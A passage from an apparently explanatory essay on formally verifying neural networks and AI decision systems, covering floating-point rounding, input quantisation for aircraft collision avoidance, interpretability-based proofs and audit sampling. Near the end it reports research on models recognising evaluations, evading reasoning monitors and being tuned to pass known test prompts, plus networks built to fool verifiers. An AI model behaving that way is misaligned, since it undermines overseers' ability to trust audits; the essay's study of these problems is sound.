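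The same requirement would be false if it applied to the whole input space. Any classifier that uses more than one label has borders between its labels, and two inputs on either side of a border can be almost identical. The loan rule, for example, treats new customers with 2,999 and 3,000 euros differently. Properties for the whole space therefore have to be of another kind, such as monotonicity, equal treatment or a ban on certain outcomes.

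The competition includes some of these too, generally for networks with few inputs. One set of 12 queries checks whether control systems with two to six inputs meet safety conditions in every state within fixed limits. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and their requirements cover broad ranges of distances, angles and speeds. Some of these 186 queries took days or never finished when researchers first posed them, and the 2026 rules allowed 116 seconds for each.

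Until recently, the standard language for such queries couldn't express a comparison between two inputs to the same network. When Biswas and Rajan tried existing verifiers on their fairness queries, the tools accepted only one input at a time. A new version of the language, released in 2026, allows several copies of a network, and the competition used it for 50 queries about monotonicity in ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the problems written in the new version. An auditor checking a small lending network for equal treatment may therefore soon have faster tools than Fairify or PyFair.

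### The network that runs

Most verifiers model a network with exact numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, the same mismatch that affected the bank's 30 percent limit on repayments. In a network's long sums, rounding can also make the result depend on the order of the additions. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. On a graphics processor, the order may vary with the software, the hardware or the number of inputs processed at once.

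Szász and colleagues showed how far the two versions can diverge by modifying a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on rounding. One modified classifier labelled 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another had the same two accuracies on a graphics processor, the higher when it processed ten images at a time and the lower when it processed one. Each classifier's weights were the same in both settings.

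They then gave the modified networks to eight verification methods, including an earlier form of the 2026 winner. Every method wrongly certified at least two of them. Szász and colleagues had built these networks to deceive, and the hardest one for the verifiers did not misbehave in any of the eight environments they tried, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary networks often behave this way. The result matters most to a bank that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust.

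Small discrepancies occur even without manipulation. The organisers of the 2025 VNN-COMP found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. The 2026 rules therefore specify the software that replays each counterexample. If an output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count as evidence against a tool that reported a proof.

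Kumar's tree models have the same problem on a smaller scale. Kumar rounded the thresholds in the formula to 32 bits, as XGBoost does, and replayed every counterexample on the real model. But the solver adds the contributions of the trees exactly, while XGBoost rounds the sum, so a proof may not hold on the real model for an input whose score is extremely close to the decision threshold.

Szász and colleagues describe what a remedy would need, though they do not offer a finished one. If the network always runs with the same precision and order of operations, a verifier that follows exactly those steps can give a valid guarantee. The bank would have to keep the hardware, the software and the number of applications processed at once unchanged.

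A cruder method is to prove that the score always stays further from the threshold than rounding could move it. Standard results in numerical analysis bound the rounding error of a sum for every order of addition, and the bound grows with the size of the numbers. For a network with numbers as large as 2⁵³ hidden inside it, the bound would be so large that the proof would fail, which is the right result for an audit.

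Fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues also mention, stores every number as a whole-number multiple of a small fixed step. Addition is then exact in any order unless a sum overflows, and rounding error from other operations, such as multiplication, has a known limit. A designer who also rounds each input to one of a few values can run such a network on every possible input.

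## Rounding a neural network's inputs so that every case can be run

An auditor who tested income band 6 only at 3,000 euros missed that the loan program approved applicants from 3,250 euros. The bank can correct the error without changing the audit by adding a line to the program that rounds each income down to the bottom of its band before the rest of the program uses it. An applicant who earns 3,300 euros then counts as earning 3,000, and the program refers them to a person, as the auditor recorded. The audit is now right about every income, but this applicant no longer gets automatic approval.

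Input quantisation applies the same idea to neural networks. If f is the network and q is a fixed rounding step, the combined system computes f(q(x)). It is cell-constant because q rounds all inputs in a cell to the same numbers. An auditor can run the network once per cell, without a solver or any knowledge of the weights.

### 860,672 runs in under a second

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed this method for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system's table of scores for left and right turns has 120 million points and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the certified computers in many aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained neural networks that approximate the table in 2.4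 megabytes. For an input between grid points, the table lookup returned the scores of the nearest point. Rounding a network's inputs to the same grid likewise gives each input the network's scores for the nearest point.

Jia and Rinard could not obtain the original training data, for regulatory reasons, so they generated a similar table with open-source software. They trained a small network with five hidden layers of 50 units and a large one with seven layers of 100. The grid has 32 distances to the other aircraft (the intruder), 41 angles to it, 41 headings for it and four speeds for each aircraft:

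32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

On a single processor core, the small network finished the whole grid in 0.384 seconds, while the large network needed 0.866. An auditor who stores the outputs can check further requirements without running the network again.

For one requirement about a nearby intruder, Jia and Rinard compared their method with ReluVal, a verifier that analyses a network's internal calculations. ReluVal took 0.622 seconds on the small network and 171 seconds on the large one. Running either network on only the grid points relevant to the requirement took 0.002 seconds. But ReluVal's task was harder, because its result covers the network without input rounding.

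The requirement applies to intruders between about 8.0 and 22.9 degrees to one side, and the grid has an angle every 9 degrees. Jia and Rinard ran the network on the 60 grid points within those limits, at 9 and 18 degrees. An intruder at 22.7 degrees is also within the limits, but the system rounds its angle to 27, which is outside them. By the paper's own definition, the check should include the points at 27 degrees, which brings the total to 90.

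### The cost of rounding

The small network recommends the same action as the table at 96.87 percent of the grid points, and the large one at 98.54 percent. These figures do not measure the loss from rounding, because rounding leaves a grid point unchanged. Jia and Rinard rely on Julian and colleagues' earlier simulations of the table to measure that loss.

In 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues found a near-collision probability of 1.472 in 10,000 with the table, which rounds its inputs, and 1.451 in 10,000 with their final networks, which do not. They attribute the networks' better results in some encounters to smoother transitions between grid points. Rounding the networks' inputs removes that advantage, though the overall difference is small.

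How coarse the rounding can be depends on the task. In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) trained networks to control five simulated robots, applying the rounding during training. For two of the robots, three bits per input, or eight levels, were enough to match the performance of ordinary networks. The others needed four, six and eight bits. When a heavily rounded network performed worse than an ordinary one, the rounding of its inputs was usually the limiting factor, probably because the network could no longer tell similar sensor readings apart.

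The rounding step must stay in the system after the audit. Jia and Rinard add it to a finished network that also works without it, so an engineer could remove it to get smoother advice without causing any visible failure. The aircraft would then run a network that the auditor had checked only at the grid points, and almost every real encounter lies between those points.

The check should also use the software and hardware that will run in flight. Jia and Rinard timed their method on a workstation that processed many inputs at once, and Szász and colleagues showed that a network can behave differently when it processes them one at a time. Running the points one at a time on the flight computer avoids this problem. Even at a millisecond each, 860,672 runs take less than 15 minutes.

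### Searching backwards from a collision

A requirement such as "turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching" covers a single piece of advice. Meeting it does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because that depends on a long sequence of advice and movement. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the rounded system always avoids collisions.

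They examined 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Julian and colleagues had divided the task this way because a single large network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. With 45 small networks, the system runs only the one that applies.

Bak and Tran assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A collision here means a near collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when they have lost their vertical separation.

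Their search starts from the collisions and works back in steps of one second:

1. Take a group of similar collisions and calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
2. Divide those earlier positions into cells and run the networks on each cell.
3. Keep the cells in which a network gives the advisory that leads to the collision, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat from the cells that remain.

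If no cells remain, the group is unreachable. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

In their first attempt, Bak and Tran divided the possible collisions by relative position (4 squares), own speed (11 ranges), intruder speed (12 ranges), heading (240 ranges), previous advisory (5) and whether the aircraft were in level flight or closing vertically (2). This gives 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 starting partitions. The search usually found a path to a collision within a minute. When they replayed the starting positions on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

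In one case, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approaches from behind an aircraft flying at 114 feet per second. The slower aircraft has already cleared the intruder's path, but the networks command a right turn until it is back in that path, and the two come within 254 feet of each other. The average collision rate in simulations can hide such a case, because a system that prevents many collisions can still cause a few.

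### A proof for very fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the aircraft's own speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They also halved the rounding steps for position and speed. This time the search proved the rounded system safe, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

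The proof covers few real flights because 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners cruise. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search found another path that also led to a collision in the original system.

The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each get 2,400 feet closer together in that time, so they could cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that the method can be extended to continuous time. This limitation doesn't affect the collisions they found, which occur at the moments they checked.

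They also measured how well random simulation would have found the failures. They ran 1.5 million encounters at a time, with starting conditions drawn evenly from the whole operating range, and repeated this 100 times:

| | Level flight | Closing vertically |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe paths per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in an unsafe path, all 150 million runs | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
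| Own speed in an unsafe path found by the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

With an average of 0.07, a tester would find nothing in about 93 percent of such batches when the aircraft are closing vertically. In level flight, the tester would almost certainly learn that the system is unsafe, but might conclude that only slow aircraft are at risk.

### Replaying a collision and transferring a proof

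If the search finds a collision in the rounded system, an auditor can replay it on the original networks to see whether it is real, as with a solver's counterexample. If the original networks avoid the collision, the auditor makes the rounding finer and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either finds a collision in the original system or proves the rounded system safe.

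The second outcome doesn't show whether the original system is safe. Two neighbouring grid points may both produce "strong left" while the network recommends "strong right" somewhere between them. The rounded system never runs the network there, so a proof about it can't rule out a collision that begins with that advice. Replaying a few flights without rounding wouldn't prove the original system safe either, for the same reason that simulation didn't. To rely on the proof, a manufacturer therefore has to install the rounded system.

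Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, checked the network without rounding its inputs, which takes more computation. They divided the inputs into 74.1 million cells, used ReluVal to find every advisory that a network might give anywhere in each cell, and then followed all the resulting movements forwards in time. The proof covers inputs between grid points, but the network analysis alone took 227 processor-hours, and the speeds of both aircraft were fixed.

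With the same two speeds, Bak and Tran proved a rounded version of their larger networks safe in 60.6 seconds. Even if all 128 virtual processors were busy throughout, that would be little more than two processor-hours. Failed proofs are also more useful with their method. Julian and Kochenderfer's method treats some movements as possible that the aircraft could never make, so when a proof fails, nobody knows whether there is a real collision to fix.

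### Controllers with the rounding built in

A designer can avoid the gap between the rounded and unrounded systems by never building an unrounded one. In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) insert the rounding step before training, so the network learns to act on the rounded values it will receive in use. Their controllers performed about as well as ordinary ones. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) also replaces the network's multiplications with small lookup tables of true-or-false values. Its controller can't run without first turning each measurement into a row of bits.

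This design also makes errors easier to repair. The tool in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) searches forwards from the starting states. If it reaches an unsafe state, it looks for an earlier cell in which a different action would have prevented this. It then changes only that cell's action, whereas retraining could introduce new errors anywhere.

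One of Kresse and colleagues' controllers steered a simulated car through 1,000 random runs without any unsafe behaviour, but the search could not certify it. The controller may still have been safe, because the search overestimates where the car can go. The tool changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. For a simulated cruise control, the tool repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never hit the car in front if that car keeps a constant speed. Kresse and colleagues describe systems with more inputs as the most important remaining challenge.

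### How fast the grid grows

With *k* levels for each of *d* inputs, the grid has *k*ᵈ cells. Jia and Rinard's large network ran about a million times a second on one core, which gives a sense of scale:

| Inputs | Levels per input | Cells | Time at a million runs a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10¹⁰ | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 6 | 100 | 10¹² | 12 days |
| 7 | 100 | 10¹⁴ | 3 years |
| 17 | 8 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 71 years |
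| 784 | 2 | 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶ | more than 10²²² years |

Adding computers helps only a little. With a thousand times as many computers, running the seven-input grid would take about a day, but at 100 levels per input, each further input multiplies the work by 100. Finer rounding also increases the work, since halving the step for five inputs multiplies the number of cells by 32.

The row with 17 inputs is for a two-legged walking robot, one of the two for which Kresse and Lampert found three bits per input sufficient. A large computing cluster could run that grid, but this would check only single actions, not whether the robot stays upright. The last row is a black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels, a common size for handwritten digits. Rounding can't simplify such an image, because each pixel already has only two values. A designer would have to combine pixels, as in the digit classifier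 that Simas audited. Running all 4.3 billion of its inputs would take about 72 minutes, but the classifier got almost a quarter of new images wrong.

Using a solver does not avoid this growth in every case. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) finds that quantisation does not make formal verification easier. For example, when a network encodes a satisfiability problem, its inputs matter only at 0 and 1, so rounding them to those two values leaves the problem as hard as before.

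The method therefore suits systems that still work well with rounded measurements and have up to about six inputs, or somewhat more if most inputs have only a few values. Collision avoidance, cruise control and lending are good candidates. The bank could replace its four lines with a neural network of any design, keep the 21 income bands as the rounding step, and check the result with the same loop over 20,664 cells.

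## Language models and other systems whose inputs cannot be listed

Suppose the bank replaces its application form with a free-form letter, and a language model reads the letter and decides. Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and compute the probability that each token comes next. The input is now the letter itself, so the 20,664 cells no longer apply.

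If the bank limits the length of a letter, the number of possible letters is still finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of texts of exactly 20 tokens is

100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of exactly 20 tokens, which is roughly one sentence. At a million runs a second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10⁸⁶ years. Including all shorter texts adds only about 0.001 percent, but each further token multiplies the work by 100,000.

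Most of these texts are gibberish, but excluding them would still leave too many to check. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ texts, which would take about three million years to check at the same speed. Rounding the inputs made the aircraft networks checkable, but it has no obvious equivalent for text. Two letters that differ only in the word "not" can require opposite decisions, so a bank that grouped similar letters into one cell could not assume that they deserve the same decision.

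### Requirements without a formula

Some requirements for text are easy to write down. If the model must never send a sixteen-digit number, because it might be a card number, the bank can add a few lines of code that block any reply containing one. A proof that this code blocks every such reply holds whatever the model writes.

"Gives no harmful advice" has no agreed formula. Whether "stop taking the tablets" is harmful depends on the tablets and the patient, and doctors may disagree. A developer can train a second model to grade the replies and require that the grade never fall below some threshold. That requirement is precise, but it applies to the two networks together, and it could be proved even if the first model gives harmful replies, as long as the second gives them passing grades.

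Language models would be hard for solvers to check even against a precise requirement. The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition had at most 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions.

### Too expensive or impossible

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that these obstacles reflect a limit of logic that no computer could overcome, rather than a shortage of computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

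Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and the policy together as one text *x*, and writes P(*x*) for "the output complies with the policy". The theorem concerns any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. Above some number *n*, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form

P(*x*) and K(*x*) > *n*

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove statements of the form K(*x*) > *n* for arbitrarily large *n*. A program could then search through all proofs until it found one for a given *n*, and print the *x* in that statement. The program needs only a description of the formal system and the number *n*, which takes about log *n* digits. For large *n*, the program is shorter than *n*, so K(*x*) is less than *n*, which contradicts the statement the system proved.

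The theorem is sound, but it does not imply Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity. The difficulty comes entirely from the second half of the statement, K(*x*) > *n*. Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove this for large *n*, and his result does not involve a policy. A verifier can certify compliance without proving anything about complexity.

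The gap appears with a simple policy under which a text complies if it contains an even number of 1s in binary. Half of all texts of any length comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful. A program can count the 1s in any text, and the record of the count is a proof. This verifier therefore certifies every compliant text, whatever its complexity. Hasan's conclusion, if true, would also apply to the proposed remedy, which attaches a proof to each output for a checker to verify. The checker is itself a fixed verifier, so some compliant outputs would have no proof to attach.

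A language model with fixed weights, fixed arithmetic and a limit on the length of prompts and replies has a finite number of possible prompts and replies. If a program can also evaluate the requirement, checking every prompt would settle the audit given enough time, even if there were 10¹⁰⁰ of them. The audit becomes impossible in principle when no program can evaluate the requirement. For instance, the requirement might be that the computer programs the model writes never crash on any input. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, and no fixed formal system can prove it for every program that meets the requirement.

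If checking every input is possible but would take a lot of computation, a proof may still be feasible because it may not have to visit every case. In the loan rule, one contradiction between two conditions ruled out 13,776 cells.

### Replacing enumeration by understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest experimental test of whether understanding a network can replace running it on every input. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network's weights carry out.

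Gross and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of several whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one layer with a single attention head, which determines how much each number in the list contributes to the output. For lists of four numbers, the 151 trained networks averaged 99.92 percent accuracy across all 16.8 million possible lists.

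For *k* = 20, there are 64²⁰ = 2¹²⁰ lists. Running a network on all of them would need about 2¹⁴⁸ arithmetic operations, which Gross and colleagues put at 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. Their shorter proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points between networks. This guarantee is about the share of all lists that a network gets right, so it is weaker than the properties of the loan rule, which allow no exceptions.

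The proof relies on how the trained networks find the largest number. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the network copies the number with the most total attention. In the list 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50 receives 3.4 parts of attention and the three 49s together receive 3, so the network outputs 50 by a small margin.

The proof has four steps:

1. Split the network's calculation into the part that sets the attention, the part that copies, and a direct path from the last number in the list to the output.
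2. Reduce each list to simpler ones, which contain its largest number, its last number and at most one other number from the list. Because attention produces a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that a network that is right on all these simpler lists is also right on the original list.
3. Test the simpler lists, assuming the least favourable order of the numbers in each.
4. Count the full lists whose simpler lists all pass. Their share is the guaranteed accuracy.

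For *k* = 20, the second and third steps leave at most about 64³ × 20 cases, or 5.2 million. But they also make the proof count a full list as an error if any of its simpler lists fails, even if the network gets the full list right. A longer list usually has more of these simpler lists, which probably explains why the guarantee falls from 95.3 percent for four numbers to 88.4 percent for twenty.

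Gross and colleagues built 102 versions of the proof. Some of the results for lists of four numbers were:

| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Run the simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts of the network separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, ignoring a known link between the parts | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplify the direct path, with a careful error bound | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
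| The same, with a cruder error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

Knowing how the parts of a network are related can tighten a proven bound, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first part adds 10 points to the correct answer when the largest number is 30 and 0 when it is 31, while the second part adds 0 points when it is 30 and 10 when it is 31. The total is always 10. A proof that bounds each part separately has to use the minimum of each, which gives a bound of 0 + 0 = 0. But if the auditor knows that the second part depends almost entirely on the largest number, the proof can add the second part's average for that number to the first part before taking the minimum, which raises the bound to 10.

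Running the model on every list gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, so understanding is valuable because it reduces the computation needed. For a given amount of computation, poorer understanding gives a weaker guarantee, because the proof has to allow for the worst case in everything it leaves unexplained. For example, a thousand unexplained errors of 0.01 each typically add up to about 0.3 if their signs are random, but a proof that uses no information about their signs must allow for a total of 10.

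Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they separately simplified each matrix that determines attention. The bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation for why such errors cancel out, which would make this a lasting obstacle.

### Attempts on larger models

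Later work used the method partly to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a researcher can turn any explanation of a network's mechanism into a proof and judge the explanation by the proof's length and the tightness of its bound. In a follow-up on networks that had learned operations from group theory, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

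Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them. A crosscoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity across many layers as a combination of a few features at a time. A proof can then follow the features from layer to layer and add up the errors.

The study tested this on a model that writes simple children's stories and has 33 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It obtained useful bounds for single layers of one type but, even at this size, none for the whole model, because several features usually act on the same neuron at once. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30 percent of the total. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this to 80 percent, which is real progress on one source of error, but made its reconstruction of the model's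 activity about 20 percent worse.

Two of the largest interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately useful work. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms fully. This had proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety research that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are more promising and already support monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

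*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for optimism about understanding language models in detail. It found that individual neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Such descriptions could eventually help with proofs, but a description that usually predicts when a neuron fires still leaves exceptions, and a proof would have to allow for the worst case in each of them.

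### Running every prompt from a template

The bank can still check a language model completely if its own code writes the prompts. The code might insert the four values from the application form into a fixed text:

```
The applicant is [age] years old, is in income band [band],
has missed [number] payments and [is / is not] an existing
customer. Answer with one word: approve, refer or refuse.
```

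This template produces 20,664 prompts. At one second each, running them all takes 5 hours and 44 minutes, and the auditor can check the answers against any property of the loan rule. The result applies to these exact prompts with the same weights, surrounding instructions, arithmetic and way of choosing the answer.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Language models often pick the next token at random, weighted by probability, so a single run shows only one of several possible answers. If each answer is a single token, the auditor can read the probabilities of all three answers from one run. The standard calculation gives every token a probability above zero, so the bank could never rule out "approve" under random selection. The bank can instead have the code always choose the most probable of the three permitted answers.

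A complete run proves nothing about other wordings. With ten ways to express each of the four facts, there are 10⁴ × 20,664 prompts, or about 207 million. At one second each, running them all would take six and a half years on one machine, or a little over two days on a thousand. If applicants can add a sentence of their own, the check does not cover the resulting prompts.

A complete run would also make the model unnecessary for those inputs, because the bank could store all 20,664 answers in a table and use that instead. The table would be faster and would remove the risk that a software update changes an answer. The model is only useful for inputs that the bank cannot list in advance.

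### What a clean random sample proves

For those inputs, the auditor can draw prompts at random and count failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the formula for missing a fault. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

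After 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. This means that if the true rate were higher, all 3,000 tests would pass less than 5 percent of the time.

The bound does not depend on the size of the model or the number of possible prompts, so it works even when the inputs cannot be listed. But it shrinks slowly as the number of clean tests grows. Showing that fewer than one reply in a million is harmful takes about three million clean tests. After 10,000 clean tests, a service that answers a million prompts a day could still give 300 harmful replies a day.

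The bound also applies only to failures that the grader detects. If the grader notices only half of the harmful replies, the bound on the rate of all harmful replies doubles to 6/*n*.

The bound holds only for the distribution from which the auditor drew the prompts. Suppose the auditor sampled ordinary customer questions, and a user then tries repeatedly to get the model to reveal other people's data. That user's prompts come from a different distribution, so finding no failures in the sample does not bound how often those attempts succeed.

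### Models that can fit any set of answers

For simple rules, an auditor can do better than random sampling by choosing the queries carefully. If the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above some income band and nobody below it, the auditor can find the threshold among 21 bands with five queries and then knows every outcome.

If the lender's model can represent any table of outcomes, the answer for one cell gives no information about the others. After 20,000 queries about different cells, the remaining 664 outcomes could be anything. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot and colleagues (2024) studied audits in which a platform may change its model afterwards, as long as it still gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. They proved that if the platform's models can fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries can beat random sampling at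 estimating properties such as the difference in approval rates between two groups. In their experiments, models with a higher capacity to fit arbitrary data were harder to audit under these conditions.

A developer who knows the test prompts can train a large language model to answer them well while leaving its other behaviour almost unchanged. An auditor can reduce this risk by keeping the prompts secret and drawing new ones for each audit, or by examining the weights as well as the answers.

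### Models that recognise tests

Keeping test prompts secret may not be enough if a model can recognise a test from the style of its prompts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

A model's text doesn't always show that it has recognized a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which its internal activity indicated that it had recognized a test, although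 its text didn't mention one. Other methods supported the finding. Lindsey adds that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading the text may become less informative.

When a model recognises a test, the result is weaker evidence about real use, even though recognition does not prove that the model behaves differently. A model that fails in 1 percent of real conversations but never in a recognisable test would pass any number of such tests. The 3/*n* bound would be correct for the test prompts but badly wrong for real conversations.

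The bank can avoid the problem by sampling real conversations after they have taken place. Nothing distinguished the sampled conversations from the others when the model answered, so the 3/*n* bound applies to the model's actual use in that period. However, any harm the auditor finds has already happened, so this method suits a gradual introduction with few customers better than a decision on whether to release the model.

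### A language model in front of a solver

A different design uses the language model only to extract facts from a text, and a solver then applies written rules to those facts. VERDICT, the system in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), uses this design to decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials.

In VERDICT, a language model translates a trial's entry criteria into a formula, then searches the patient's record for each fact the formula needs. If the record doesn't contain a fact, a written policy may supply a default value; otherwise the fact stays open. An SMT solver then looks for values of the open facts with which the patient meets all the criteria. If the solver finds such values, VERDICT reports the patient as eligible and lists the values as assumptions. A related type of solver finds the smallest set of changes that would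 reverse the decision.

The treatment of open facts can change the decision. In the loan formula, a missing payment record counts as two missed payments and leads to a referral. If the bank used VERDICT without such a policy, the solver could assume that an applicant without a record had missed no payments, which would lead to approval. The output would include this assumption, but somebody would have to read it.

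VERDICT using GPT-5-mini agreed with the official human judgment on 83.8 percent of 363 patient-trial pairs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of eligible patients it found with the share of its "eligible" decisions that were right, was 0.828. The best system without a solver scored 0.776 with the same model. Another system with a solver scored only 0.700, so adding a solver does not guarantee better decisions.

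The study traced all 59 disagreements with the official judgments:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| VERDICT filled in missing information differently | 31 |
| The official judgment was looser than strict eligibility | 14 |
| The language model misinterpreted the text | 10 |
| A criterion concerned something that no patient record can settle | 3 |
| The trial's description was incomplete | 1 |

None of these causes is a solver error, since the solver gave the right answer for the formula it received. The ten misinterpretations are 2.8 percent of the 363 decisions, but that figure excludes any that did not lead to a disagreement. A separate check found that VERDICT had translated 94.3 percent of the criteria entirely correctly.

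The solver did improve consistency. Even when language models without a solver received the facts, the policy and the default values it prescribed, they followed the policy in at most 81 percent of cases. The reasons they gave were also unreliable. When a model named the obstacles to a patient's eligibility and the researchers removed them from the record, even the best system changed its decision in only 65 percent of cases. A clinician found about a fifth of the altered records faulty, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. For VERDICT the rate is 100 percent by construction if the changes are made in the formula. If they are made in the patient's record, the language model has to read it again and may make a mistake.

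*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) uses a similar combination to check official explanations rather than to make decisions. The system examines letters about CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. OpenAI's o1 model translates the regulations and the agency's stated reason into formulas, and a solver checks whether the reason, the facts and the outcome are compatible with the law. An unsat result means the explanation fails to justify the outcome, even if the outcome is right.

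Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla took 50 cases from appeal hearings and made a second version of each by reversing the outcome. The solver classified 97.7 percent of the evaluated versions correctly. This was an easy test, because reversing the outcome produces letters that contradict themselves, such as one that grants benefits because the applicant earns too much. The system was less accurate at naming the regulation involved, with F1 scores from 0.51 for cases about income to 0.83 for cases about citizenship.

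A harder test would use letters that give a false reason but leave the outcome unchanged. In the paper's worked example, the rule is that an income above the limit implies ineligibility, and the system encodes the agency's explanation as the same implication. Suppose an agency wrongly rejects someone whose income is below the limit. Both implications remain true because their condition is not met, and neither contradicts the rejection. Unless the formula separately includes the letter's claim that the income is above the limit, the solver returns sat and the false explanation passes.

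The same example shows how much the result depends on extraction. The system compared the applicant's monthly income of $2,678.41 with a limit of $2,082. According to the hearing record, that limit applies to households with a special eligibility status, and the ordinary limit for one person was $1,354. The applicant's income exceeded both limits, so the choice between them did not affect the result. For someone with an income of $1,800, the two limits give opposite results, and the solver would correctly derive whichever one followed from the limit it received.

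The bank could use this design for its letters. A language model would read the applicant's income from the letter, ordinary code would sort it into a band, and the four-line rule would decide. The missed payments would still come from the bank's database. An exhaustive check of the rule covers every income band, so the ban on approvals after three missed payments holds even if the model misreads every letter, provided the database is right.

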